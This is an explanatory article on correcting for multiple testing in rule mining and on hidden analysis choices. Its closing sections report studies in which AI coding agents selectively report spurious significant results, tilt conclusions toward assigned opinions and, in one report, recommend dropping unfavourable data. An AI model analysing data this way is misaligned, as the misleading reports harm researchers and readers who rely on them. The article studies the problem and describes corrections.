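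Pretraining can also introduce a new kind of leakage. The original TabPFN learned only from artificial tables, which can't have contained the hepatitis patients. "Real-TabPFN" (Garg and colleagues, 2025) continued its training on real tables to improve accuracy. Anyone testing such a model on the hepatitis table, which has been public since 1988, has to check that the table was not in the training data. Language models have a similar problem. "Elephants Never Forget" (Bordt and colleagues, 2024) found that some had memorised popular public tables and predicted better on tables that were in their training data.

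Another proposed remedy is to generate extra patients. A program that learns from 155 patients and then produces 1,000 artificial ones adds no observations of hepatitis, although it may add assumptions. The artificial patients can also make a weak association look statistically significant. For example, the association between liver size and survival has a p-value of about 0.33, but if a generator reproduced the same proportions in a table ten times as large, the p-value would fall to 0.002.

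Extra rows may still help to train a model if the analyst generates them only from the training rows and tests only on real patients. Splitting the data before adding rows matters even when the extra rows are plain copies. If an analyst balances the hepatitis table by including each death four times and then splits it into five parts, more than 99% of the deaths in any test part will have a copy in the training rows.

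In August 2026, the news report *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) warned that generative AI could make researchers believe in biological effects that aren't real. The warning was based on a January opinion article, *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026). Omics is the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. The opinion article considers whether an undetected fabrication could lead to a false biological finding in each of ten uses of generative AI. It contains no new data and doesn't document a false discovery.

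Burger is least worried when the output is only a hypothesis. If a program proposes a useless drug candidate, laboratory tests will probably reject it, though they take time and money. Generated data used as evidence are more dangerous, but Burger considers artificial control samples relatively safe. Fabricated oddities would make the control group more varied, which would make a real difference harder to detect but would not create a false one. *Anticipating hallucinated scientific discoveries in biology*, from the French research organisation CEA, adds that generating extra patients for the disease group would be "highly risky".

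The argument about controls depends on how the generator fails. A generator that produces odd cases does make the control group more varied, but one that produces only typical cases makes the group too uniform, so small differences from real patients will look significant. A generator trained on another laboratory's data might also shift every control in the same direction. Burger does assume that the generated data are "not obviously biased", but a researcher with few real controls for comparison may be unable to check this.

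Burger told Öz that the usual danger is that software distorts real data somewhere in a long chain of processing. The cancer microbiome data went wrong in much the same way without generative AI, and Gihawi and colleagues could find the error because the raw counts were still available.

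## Correcting for the number of patterns searched

An analyst who avoids every kind of leakage can still report a coincidence by searching hundreds of patterns and keeping the best. Even if no feature in a table were related to survival, up to one pattern in 20 would have a p-value of 0.05 or less, so a search through 338 patterns could find about 17 such patterns.

The standard of evidence therefore has to rise with the number of candidate patterns, meaning all the patterns the search could have reported, not only those it did. *Discovering significant rules* (Webb, 2006) shows why, using random tables of 10,000 rows and 100 two-valued columns, with both values equally likely and no column related to any other. In one such table, 12 rules had a support above 26%, when the expected value for a rule with one condition is 25%. If an analyst corrected for just those 12 rules, two of them would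 pass, each with a p-value of 0.0011. But those 12 had been selected from a far larger set of candidates because their support was high by chance.

Webb generated 100 random tables in this way and asked for the best 1,000 rules from each. He got 1,000 every time, even when each rule had to pass a significance test at the 5% level. When he corrected for the size of the whole search, he got none.

### A worked significance test

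The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists 13 features with two values each in the hepatitis table. A rule about survival can use one of these 26 values as its condition or combine the values of two features. There are 78 pairs of features with four combinations each, so there are 26 + 312 = 338 possible conditions.

Imagine that one of these rules covers 50 patients, of whom 46 survived. At the base rate, about ten of the 50 would have died, but only four did. Fisher's exact test takes the 32 deaths in the table and the 50 patients in the group as fixed. It then calculates what share of all the ways to distribute the deaths among the 155 patients would put four or fewer in the group:

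$$p = \sum_{j=0}^{4} \frac{\binom{32}{j}\binom{123}{50-j}}{\binom{155}{50}} \approx 0.0048$$

*A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) recommends this test as the first choice for rules. The faster chi-squared test sometimes picks rules that don't hold in new data at all.

A p-value of 0.0048 would be good evidence for the rule if a doctor had written down this one rule in advance. It is very weak evidence for the best of 338 rules, because even if none of them had anything to do with survival, chance alone could produce up to 1.6 results this good on average.

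The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The analyst divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/338, or 0.00015. This works however much the rules overlap, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. The imaginary rule's p-value is about 32 times the threshold. The rule would need 49 survivors out of 50 to pass, as 48 would narrowly miss.

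If the true survival rate for such patients is 92%, a sample of 50 would contain 49 or more survivors only about 8% of the time, so the corrected test would usually miss a real and fairly large difference.

Multiplying a p-value by the number of tests and comparing the result with 0.05 is equivalent to the correction above. The table shows the results for the imaginary rule and for real patterns in the hepatitis data. Patients with a missing value are counted as not meeting the condition. The last column is for a search like TabProbe's, in which any column can be the outcome. Including survival, there are 14 two-valued columns, which give 28 possible outcomes. Each outcome has 338 possible conditions, for a total of 9,464 rules.

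| Rule | Patients | With the outcome | p-value | × 338 | × 9,464 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary rule: survives | 50 | 46 | 0.0048 | 1 | 1 |
| Antiviral and malaise: survives | 78 | 69 | 0.0041 | 1 | 1 |
| Malaise alone: survives | 93 | 84 | 0.000046 | 0.016 | 0.43 |
| Malaise and anorexia: survives | 92 | 84 | 0.000011 | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| Rarer ascites value: dies | 20 | 14 | 0.0000003 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

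Products above 1 appear as 1, because a probability can't be higher.

Karabulut and colleagues published two rules as their opening example. One, "antiviral and malaise", fails even the milder correction. The other, "malaise and anorexia", passes if the search covered only survival, but fails if it covered every column. The ascites pattern passes easily in both cases, but TabProbe's thresholds would almost certainly have excluded it. The count of 9,464 is too low, because TabProbe also used the six columns of measurements, such as age and bilirubin.

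### Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg and the false discovery rate

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) compares it with alternatives using a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial compared the treatments on 15 outcomes after treatment began, such as bleeding and death. The trial report described a substantially lower death rate for one treatment (p = 0.0095), without correcting for the other 14 comparisons.

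The Bonferroni threshold here is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, for every test. Two other procedures first rank the p-values from smallest to largest. With $m$ tests, they work as follows.

- **Holm.** Compare the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stop at the first failure. Accept everything before it. The threshold can rise because each accepted pattern leaves one fewer that might be a false positive.
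- **Benjamini-Hochberg.** Find the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$. Accept the patterns ranked 1 to $k$, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 (deaths) | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
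| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

Without any correction, nine of the 15 p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni and Holm each accept the same three differences, which concern allergic reactions and bleeding. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts those three and the difference in deaths. The ten largest p-values miss their thresholds under all three procedures. Four of them lie between 0.0278 and 0.0459, and six are above 0.3.

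Benjamini-Hochberg accepts more patterns than Holm because it controls a different error. Holm, like Bonferroni, limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of reporting at least one false positive. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the patterns reported (counted as zero when none are reported). The false discovery rate takes into account that one false pattern in a list of 40 is a much smaller problem than one in a list of two. If every candidate is spurious, the two rates are equal, because every reported pattern is then a false positive.

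Benjamini and Hochberg concluded that the trial's claim about deaths had adequate support. That is a little generous, because a 5% false discovery rate is an average over the lists the procedure produces and doesn't give each finding a 95% chance of being real. The difference in deaths had the weakest evidence of the four findings, so it is more likely than the others to be false. The result also depends on which tests are corrected together. The trial made 40 comparisons in four groups, and a Bonferroni correction for all 40 would have lowered the threshold to 0.00125, which only two of these 15 comparisons would meet.

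Hämäläinen and Webb suggest controlling the family-wise error rate when most candidate patterns are probably spurious, or when a false discovery would be intolerable, such as when doctors adopt a new treatment. They say researchers often prefer to control the false discovery rate in exploratory work. A list of hepatitis rules meant for further study fits the exploratory case fairly well.

But rules extracted from one table create two problems for Benjamini-Hochberg. The first is that its guarantee covers only tests that are independent or positively related in certain ways. The hepatitis rules may not meet this condition because they come in opposites. If patients with malaise survive unusually often, patients without it survive unusually rarely. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure allows for any relationship between tests, but it divides every threshold by $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}$,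 which is 6.4 for 338 rules. On the trial's p-values, it accepts only three rules. This much caution may be unnecessary, because the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee often holds outside its stated conditions.

The other problem is that a single association can add many rules to the list. Twenty-four rules combine malaise with a value of another feature, and many of them will have small p-values only because malaise does. Each one that passes raises the threshold for the next. The imaginary rule would pass on a list of at least 33 accepted rules, so a few strong associations, repeated in many combinations, could get it accepted.

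### Permutation when rules overlap

Overlap has the opposite effect on Bonferroni, making it too strict. If all 338 rules picked out the same patients, they would amount to one test and the right threshold would be 0.05, but Bonferroni would still require 0.00015. Real rules overlap only partly, so the right threshold lies between the two. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described a method in 1993 that finds it from the table itself. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015) explains how the method applies to pattern mining.

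1. Shuffle the outcomes among the 155 patients, as in the permutation test of a whole pipeline.
2. Test all 338 rules on the shuffled table and record only the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times.
4. Set the threshold so that only 5% of the recorded values are at or below it.

A rule's corrected p-value is the share of shuffled tables in which the best of all 338 rules did at least as well as that rule did in the real table. The shuffled tables show how good the best rule would look if no feature mattered. Shuffling the outcomes preserves the overlaps between rules, so the correction doesn't treat nearly identical tests as fully separate.

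*Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) argues for resampling because Bonferroni has too little power, or probability of detecting a real association, to be useful in data mining. Webb's experiments suggest that this depends on the number of rows. He built tables of 10,000 rows with 40 true rules, in which the outcome followed the condition between 55% and 100% of the time, against a base rate of 50%. Bonferroni found all 40 rules in every table and made no false discoveries. In a table of 155 rows, the loss of power is much more serious, as the imaginary rule shows, so it makes sense to use resampling to recover as much power as the overlaps between patterns allow.

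Shuffling the outcomes breaks every association with survival at once, so it cannot test whether anorexia helps predict survival once malaise is known. For that, an analyst would have to break the link between anorexia and survival but keep the one between malaise and survival. Webb points out that no single way of shuffling can do this for every rule in a search.

### Rules too small to count

Some candidates don't need to be part of the correction at all. Suppose that a rule predicting death covers $x$ patients. The strongest possible evidence for it would be that all $x$ of them died. *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* gives the p-value in that case, which for the hepatitis table is

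$$\psi(x) = \frac{\binom{32}{x}}{\binom{155}{x}}$$

| Patients covered, all of whom died | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0081 |
| 4 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 |

The Bonferroni threshold for 338 rules is 0.00015. To meet it, a rule predicting death must cover at least six patients, even if all of them died. A rule predicting survival must cover at least 34, even if all of them survived, because survival is much more common than death in this table.

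In 1990 the statistician Robert Tarone saw how to turn this into an advantage. A rule that can't reach the threshold can't produce a false positive either. As *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) explains, such untestable patterns don't increase the family-wise error rate, so the analyst can leave them out of the count. A lower count gives a less strict threshold, and that in turn may make some smaller rules testable again. The solution is to take the largest threshold at which the two agree. In the notation of this example, with $m(\delta)$ for the number of rules that could reach a threshold $\delta$, the formula in *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) becomes

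$$\delta^* = \max\{\delta : \delta \cdot m(\delta) \le 0.05\}$$

Suppose only 173 of the 338 conditions covered at least five patients. Dividing 0.05 by 173 gives 0.000289, just above 0.000288, the p-value when all five patients covered by a rule died. Rules that cover five patients would then be testable after all.

LAMP (limitless-arity multiple-testing procedure), which Terada and colleagues published in 2013, applies Tarone's idea to rules with any number of conditions. Adding a condition to a rule never enlarges the group of patients it covers, so once that group is too small to be testable, the algorithm can skip every longer rule that includes the same conditions. *Predicting heart failure onset in the general population* used LAMP to search combinations of up to four factors. The researchers multiplied their p-values by 470,700, so a combination needed an uncorrected p-value of about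 one in ten million to count as significant.

Tarone's method can leave some candidate rules out of the count because it chooses them without looking at which patients died. It uses only the number of patients each condition covers and the total number of deaths. Webb's 12 random rules, by contrast, had passed a filter on support, which depends on the outcomes and so favours rules that look good by chance.

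Llinares López and colleagues combined Tarone's idea with the permutation method. Their program searches the table for patterns only once, instead of once per shuffle, and ran up to a thousand times faster than its predecessor. Speed hardly matters with 338 rules and 155 patients, but it matters once rules can have five or six conditions.

### Whether each condition adds anything

In the table of hepatitis rules, "malaise and anorexia" has a smaller p-value than "malaise alone", but this doesn't show that anorexia matters. The p-value only shows that the two conditions together are associated with survival, and a rule that includes malaise has that association whatever else an analyst adds to it. Hämäläinen and Webb call such rules superfluous and give a medical example of the harm they can do. If one group of genes causes a disease, a search will also find many rules that combine those genes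 with irrelevant ones. Doctors might then offer preventive care only to people who have the whole combination.

Webb's remedy is to test each condition in a rule separately. The analyst uses Fisher's exact test to check whether, among patients who meet all the other conditions, those who also meet this one have the outcome more often. The rule counts as productive only if it passes all of these tests and also does better than the base rate.

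Only one of the 93 patients with malaise lacked anorexia, and that patient died. If anorexia made no difference, the probability that this patient would be among the group's nine deaths is 9/93, or 0.097, which isn't significant even without a correction. In the other published rule, the antiviral condition has a p-value of 1, because all 15 patients with malaise who took no antivirals survived.

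These tests and the correction for the size of the search remove many rules. From a table of 3,177 gene sequences, Webb extracted 9,463 rules with up to five conditions, after discarding rules in which one condition implied another. In 5,465 of them, every condition appeared to help. When he required the improvements to be significant at the 5% level, 2,251 rules remained, and correcting for the whole search left 75.

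#### The forest cover rules

The standard way to mine rules is to keep those with high support and high confidence. Hämäläinen and Webb report that in Covtype, a public table of 581,012 plots of forest land, the top 197,183,686 rules found this way are all negative dependencies. For each of these rules, the outcome is less common when the condition holds than in the table as a whole.

This happens because the table records soil in 40 yes-or-no columns, one for each soil type, and exactly one of them is "yes" for each plot. Suppose that soil types A and B each cover 1% of the plots. The rule "not B, therefore not A" has a high confidence of 98/99, or 98.99%, but 99% of all plots are not A, so knowing that a plot isn't B makes "not A" very slightly less likely. The 40 columns produce vast numbers of such combinations, all with very high support because nearly every plot lacks nearly every soil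 type.

The dependencies are real rather than due to chance, and more rows would confirm them, but they run in the opposite direction to what the rules suggest. Comparing the rules with the base rate is enough to reject them, with or without a correction for multiple testing. A correction wouldn't help an analyst who never made that comparison. Setting an outcome threshold of 80% when the survival rate is 79% is a mild form of the same mistake.

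### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on multiple testing uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It behaves like the payout of a fair one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20 dollars or more, so an e-value of 20 is significant at the 5% level.

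Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025) proved in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* that every method for controlling the false discovery rate is a special case of one general procedure based on e-values. They used this form to improve some older methods with no trade-off. On the 15 p-values from the heart attack trial, with the false discovery rate set at 10%, the original Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure accepts three results and the improved version accepts five. The theory also lets researchers choose which error rate to control after seeing the results. For example, they can switch to the stricter family-wise error rate if the evidence is stronger than they had hoped.

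*A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) did the same for Benjamini-Hochberg. The original procedure is stricter than its target requires. If half of the candidates are real, a target of 5% holds the false discovery rate to 2.5%. Goeman's version, called closed BH, relaxes the threshold for some p-values when others are much smaller than they need to be. It never accepts fewer patterns than the original and often accepts more, such as 15 instead of 12 in a set of 34 tests at the 10% level. On the 15 p-values from the trial, both versions accept four at the 5% level and nine at the 10% level. The gain is largest when many of the candidates are real, which is seldom true of rules that a program generates by combining features.

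All of these procedures need a list of candidates, but when a language model reads a table and proposes rules, nobody knows how many others it could have proposed. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied a similar problem. They had AI agents look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as a tendency to draw orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. Without correction, between 40% and 95% of the patterns the agents reported were false.

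Their first solution was to use half of the available queries to find patterns and the other half to test them with new outputs. They turned each p-value into an e-value with the formula $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, and applied a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values. This brought the false discovery rate down to about their 10% target, but it lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. One reason is that the conversion weakens the evidence. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the imaginary hepatitis rule's p-value of 0.0048 becomes an e-value of about 12, which wouldn't be significant at the 5% level even for a single test.

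Another reason is that the analyst has to fix the maximum number of hypotheses beforehand, and setting it too high makes every test stricter. The new method, DISCO, corrects for the number that the agent actually tested. To keep this correction valid, DISCO shows the agent only a rough grade of the evidence so far for each hypothesis. The agent also can't retest a hypothesis once the evidence has passed a preset level or the agent has tested it a preset number of times. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

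An analyst with a small table can use only part of this approach. Madras and colleagues could always generate new outputs from the model they were studying, but the hepatitis table has a fixed set of 155 patients. If a language model has seen all 155 rows before proposing a rule, correcting only for the number of rules it wrote down repeats the mistake of correcting for only 12 rules in Webb's random table.

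### The case against correcting

Some researchers reject these corrections altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case in "No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons" (1990). He argued that corrections prevent false positives only by causing researchers to miss real associations. He also objected that they are based on the premise that chance explains everything in the data, which he considered odd for studying nature, where events follow regular laws. He thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong, because otherwise they will overlook important ones.

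A correction can reject a rule because of how many other rules the analyst tested. When Webb mined a table of supermarket purchases for rules with one condition, 65 rules passed the corrected test. When he allowed up to five conditions, only 51 did. At least 14 of the original rules no longer passed because he had also tested longer ones, even though the evidence for them was the same. A critic can fairly ask why the evidence that two products sell together should depend on what else the analyst tested.

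How well Rothman's advice works depends on how many of the candidate patterns are real. Suppose an analyst tests 338 patterns at the 5% level without a correction, and each real pattern has an 80% chance of passing. If 200 are real, the analyst will report about 160 true patterns and seven false ones, and the advice works well. If only ten are real, the list will contain about eight true patterns and 16 false ones. Epidemiologists usually have some reason to suspect the exposures they study, so their work may be closer to the first case. A program that tries every combination of features doesn't select them for such reasons, so its results are probably much closer to the second. Rothman's argument is therefore weakest for patterns extracted by a program, though it does support treating them as leads, as long as nobody presents them as findings.

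Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima offer a different alternative in "Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons" (2012). They doubt that many effects are exactly zero and would rather estimate all of them together than test them one at a time. Their tool is a hierarchical model, which treats the true effects as varying around a common average and pulls each estimate towards that average. In the simplest version, with an observed difference $d$ from the average and a standard error $\sigma$, the new estimate of the difference is

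$$\hat{d} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, d$$

Here $\tau$ is the spread of the true effects, which the model estimates from all the results. The survival rate of the imaginary rule's group is 12.6 percentage points above the base rate, with a standard error of about 5.7 points. If the true differences among the 338 rules have a spread of 10 points, the estimate shrinks only to 9.5 points. If the spread is 3 points, it shrinks to 2.7. Bonferroni requires stronger evidence but leaves the estimate at 12.6, so any rule that passes will tend to look stronger than it is. The hierarchical model also corrects this exaggeration.

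Webb objects that shrinking estimates in this way ignores how many rules the analyst considered. That is true of methods that shrink every estimate by a fixed amount, which were common in rule mining when he wrote. In a hierarchical model, the other rules affect how much each estimate shrinks. If most of the 338 rules reflect only noise, the estimate of $\tau$ will be small and all the differences will shrink sharply. The simple formula treats the rules' errors as independent, but the rules overlap and come from the same 155 patients. This is a more serious problem for a small table, and a model that allowed for the overlaps would be much harder to fit.

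The hierarchical model needs the results for all 338 rules. Someone who receives only the best rule can't estimate $\tau$ or apply Bonferroni. An analyst who publishes the 46-out-of-50 rule should therefore also publish its uncorrected and corrected p-values, the number of rules tested (338) and, ideally, the results for the other 337. If the analyst also tried several ways of coding the features or filling in missing values, 338 is too low a count.

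## Analysis choices that multiply the search unseen

Before counting 338 rules, an analyst has to make other choices, such as which patients to include and how to handle missing values. Analysts often make these choices while looking at the data, and few record the alternatives. A correction for 338 tests then covers only part of the search.

Even a routine decision can reverse a pattern. The hepatitis table is missing liver size for ten patients, five of whom survived. An analyst could defend at least three ways of handling the missing values.

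| The ten patients without a liver size | Survivors, enlarged liver | Survivors, liver not enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 96 of 120 (80%) | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| Fill in the commoner value, "enlarged" | 101 of 130 (78%) | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| Count them as not enlarged | 96 of 120 (80%) | 27 of 35 (77%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but counting the ten as not enlarged makes patients with an enlarged liver look slightly better off than the others instead of worse off.

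Now suppose the analyst faces five choices, with three options for each.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Exclusions | Nobody; children; patients with incomplete records |
| Cut-point for "high" bilirubin | The median; the laboratory's upper limit; the value that best separates survivors from deaths |
| Outcome | Death; ascites; either one |
| Model setting | An outcome threshold of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 |
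| Explanation to show | Extracted rules; SHAP values; permutation importance |

Together these allow $3^5 = 243$ analyses. If no feature were related to the outcomes, and each analysis ended in one test at the 5% level, about 12 of the 243 would be significant on average. Because the analyses share most of their patients, the false positives would tend to occur together, so many tables would have none and a few would have dozens.

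Analysts can easily overlook their choice of explanation because picking one doesn't feel like running a test. SHAP and Rule of Thumb gave opposite results for how age affected one patient's predicted diabetes risk, so an analyst who saw both and reported only one would have made a choice that readers can't see. In *Position*, McCormick (2026) calls it "narrative collapse" when someone reports one resolved story although the data fit several incompatible ones. Ranking the factors doesn't solve this unless the analyst also states which explanations conflict and what evidence would distinguish them. McCormick thinks language models make the problem worse because they quickly produce fluent single stories, but leaves open how often this happens.

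### When a single test is one of many

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that analysts who run only one test, and conclude that they have nothing to correct for, can still get wrong p-values. Let $y$ be the data, $\phi$ the full set of analysis choices and $T$ the resulting test.

- A researcher with a plan fixed in advance computes $T(y;\phi)$.
- A researcher who is fishing computes $T(y;\phi_1)$, $T(y;\phi_2)$ and so on, and reports the best.
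- A researcher who lets the data guide the analysis computes $T(y;\phi(y))$. This is one test, but different data would have led to a different one.

Gelman and Loken think researchers usually let the data guide their analysis, with no intention to cheat. A p-value describes how a procedure would behave across all the datasets that chance might have produced. If other data would have led to other tests, those tests are part of the procedure even though nobody ran them.

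For example, suppose an analyst plots the results of a useless treatment in three separate age groups, then tests only the group with the strongest difference. She runs one test at the 5% level, but she would have tested whichever group looked strongest, so her chance of a false positive is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%.

One of Gelman and Loken's cases is a 2013 psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. The data came from 100 online volunteers and 24 students. Beall and Tracy combined the two colours, although a difference in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted their theory. They compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. A paper on fertility and voting in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Nine of the 24 students in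 Beall and Tracy's sample didn't meet the study's own rule for inclusion.

Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, based on earlier research. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. They argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for tests they never ran, because anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted reasoning about data that never occurred. A researcher may still report the pattern as an observation, without claiming that chance would rarely produce it.

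This also limits what full disclosure can achieve. In 2016 the American Statistical Association stated that drawing valid conclusions from p-values requires knowing how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but added that one also needs to know which analyses the researchers would have done if the data had been different.

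### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

A search can also be spread across many research groups, none of which sees all of it. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) recruits about 10,000 people in the United States every two years, and its latest release has more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free software automates most of the work.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (*PLOS Biology*, 2025), Suchak, Aliu and colleagues looked for papers that used the NHANES survey to link a single predictor to a health condition. They searched two databases for titles that combined "NHANES" with words such as "association" and "population", and two researchers screened the results. They found 341 such papers in 147 journals, with about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022,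 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but they didn't check whether any particular paper had used them.

Depression was the condition studied most often, with 28 papers, each proposing a different association or a new version of an old one. None corrected for the tests in the other papers. When Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure to all 28 p-values together, only 13 associations remained significant.

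That result depends heavily on the method. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have accepted all 28 associations, because every p-value in the list was below 0.05. Neither result is reliable, because the 28 include only published associations, and Suchak and colleagues say they couldn't determine how many hypotheses researchers might have tested.

They found signs of unrecorded choices in the survey years that the papers used. Fourteen papers studied an index of inflammation calculated from blood counts, and only four used all the available years. Two of the fourteen linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although diabetes data were available from 1999 to 2020. The ten two-year surveys from 1999 to 2018 can form 55 different unbroken periods, so the choice of years alone allows many different analyses. Many papers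 also reported results for particular age groups or for one sex. This doesn't prove that anyone searched for significance, because some years may lack a needed variable, but the papers that used only some of the years didn't give that reason.

A follow-up from December 2025, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same exposure and outcome as at least one other paper. Three exposure-outcome pairs had six papers each. The yearly number of these duplicates rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

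In July 2025, the *Journal of Global Health* issued reporting rules for studies of open data (*Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*), partly to prevent duplicate papers and misuse of statistics. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) suggests ways for editors, reviewers and readers to recognise formulaic papers. Suchak and colleagues also want data holders to require an application number that every resulting paper must cite, and they name UK Biobank as a model. The number would show who requested which data, but not how many analyses they ran.

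### AI agents as data analysts

AI agents that write and run their own code make each additional analysis almost effortless. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Anthropic's Claude Code a table of 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. The agent tested every pair of columns, disclosed that it had done so, and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer monthly leisure activities (p = 0.019). A table with just 11 unrelated columns has 55 pairs, so on average about one would have a p-value that small by chance.

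In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often agents report significant results when no effect exists. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes, none of which the programme affected, and asked the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. Picking the best of 18 independent outcomes would produce a significant result only about 60% of the time, so GPT-6-Luna probably also varied the subgroup or the regression model, which the instructions left open.

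The individual analyses were sound. In a related experiment, programs that GPT-6-Luna had written gave significant results in only 4% to 6% of new datasets that contained no real effect, as correct tests should. The false positives came from choosing among such programs. Some agents tried to correct for multiple testing, but this didn't solve the problem because they had used the data to decide which tests to count.

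#### How far agents disagree

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI agents 4,946 times on three datasets. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate for each dataset. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs. In the remaining runs, agents given the same task still often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Agents told to search hard for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told to expect the hypothesis to be false. On data from a trial of programming with AI, the agents looking for support also removed outliers much more often.

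In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fitted 100 models and chose one to report. Each set of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The agents received the same data but opposite opinions, such as for or against immigration, and tended to reach conclusions that matched the opinion they were given. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the final reports, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they checked. A reader who sees only the reported model therefore has little chance of noticing the selection.

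Findings like this can quickly become outdated. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect of assigned opinions with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Yet GPT-6-Luna found significant results in 98% of the datasets with no effect, so an agent that ignores an assigned opinion may still search for a striking result.

Bias can also enter after the estimates are finished. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. It declared the hypothesis supported in 10% of runs with neutral instructions and in 90% when they told it to look for supporting findings, although the estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict.

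*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that some users of an agent for comparing product versions asked it to find any week with a significant result, and that the agent recommended removing unfavourable days in a number of sessions. The developers now audit completed sessions for such searches.

### Replaying the agent and testing in sequence

Gelman says a valid p-value requires knowing what analysis the researcher would have done on different data. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate this for an AI agent, which, unlike a human researcher, can be reset and rerun.

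1. The agent analyses the full table and reports an analysis with p-value $u$.
2. The researcher draws many smaller random samples of the rows and runs the agent's finished program on each. Some samples give a p-value of $u$ or less, and the others give a higher one.
3. Fresh copies of the agent analyse these samples with the original instructions. Let $a_1$ be how often they choose the same analysis when its p-value is $u$ or less, and $a_0$ how often they choose it otherwise.
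4. The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether the result looks weaker than the reported one or at least as strong, the p-value stays the same. In one test, GPT-6-Luna compared six measures of support for welfare and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.0123), although it had described looking at the others as only a "breadth check". Its copies chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 samples where the result looked at least as strong, but in only 32 of 500 where it looked weaker. The corrected p-value is 0.030, so the finding still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker.

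In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5%. But when the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 50% of datasets, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

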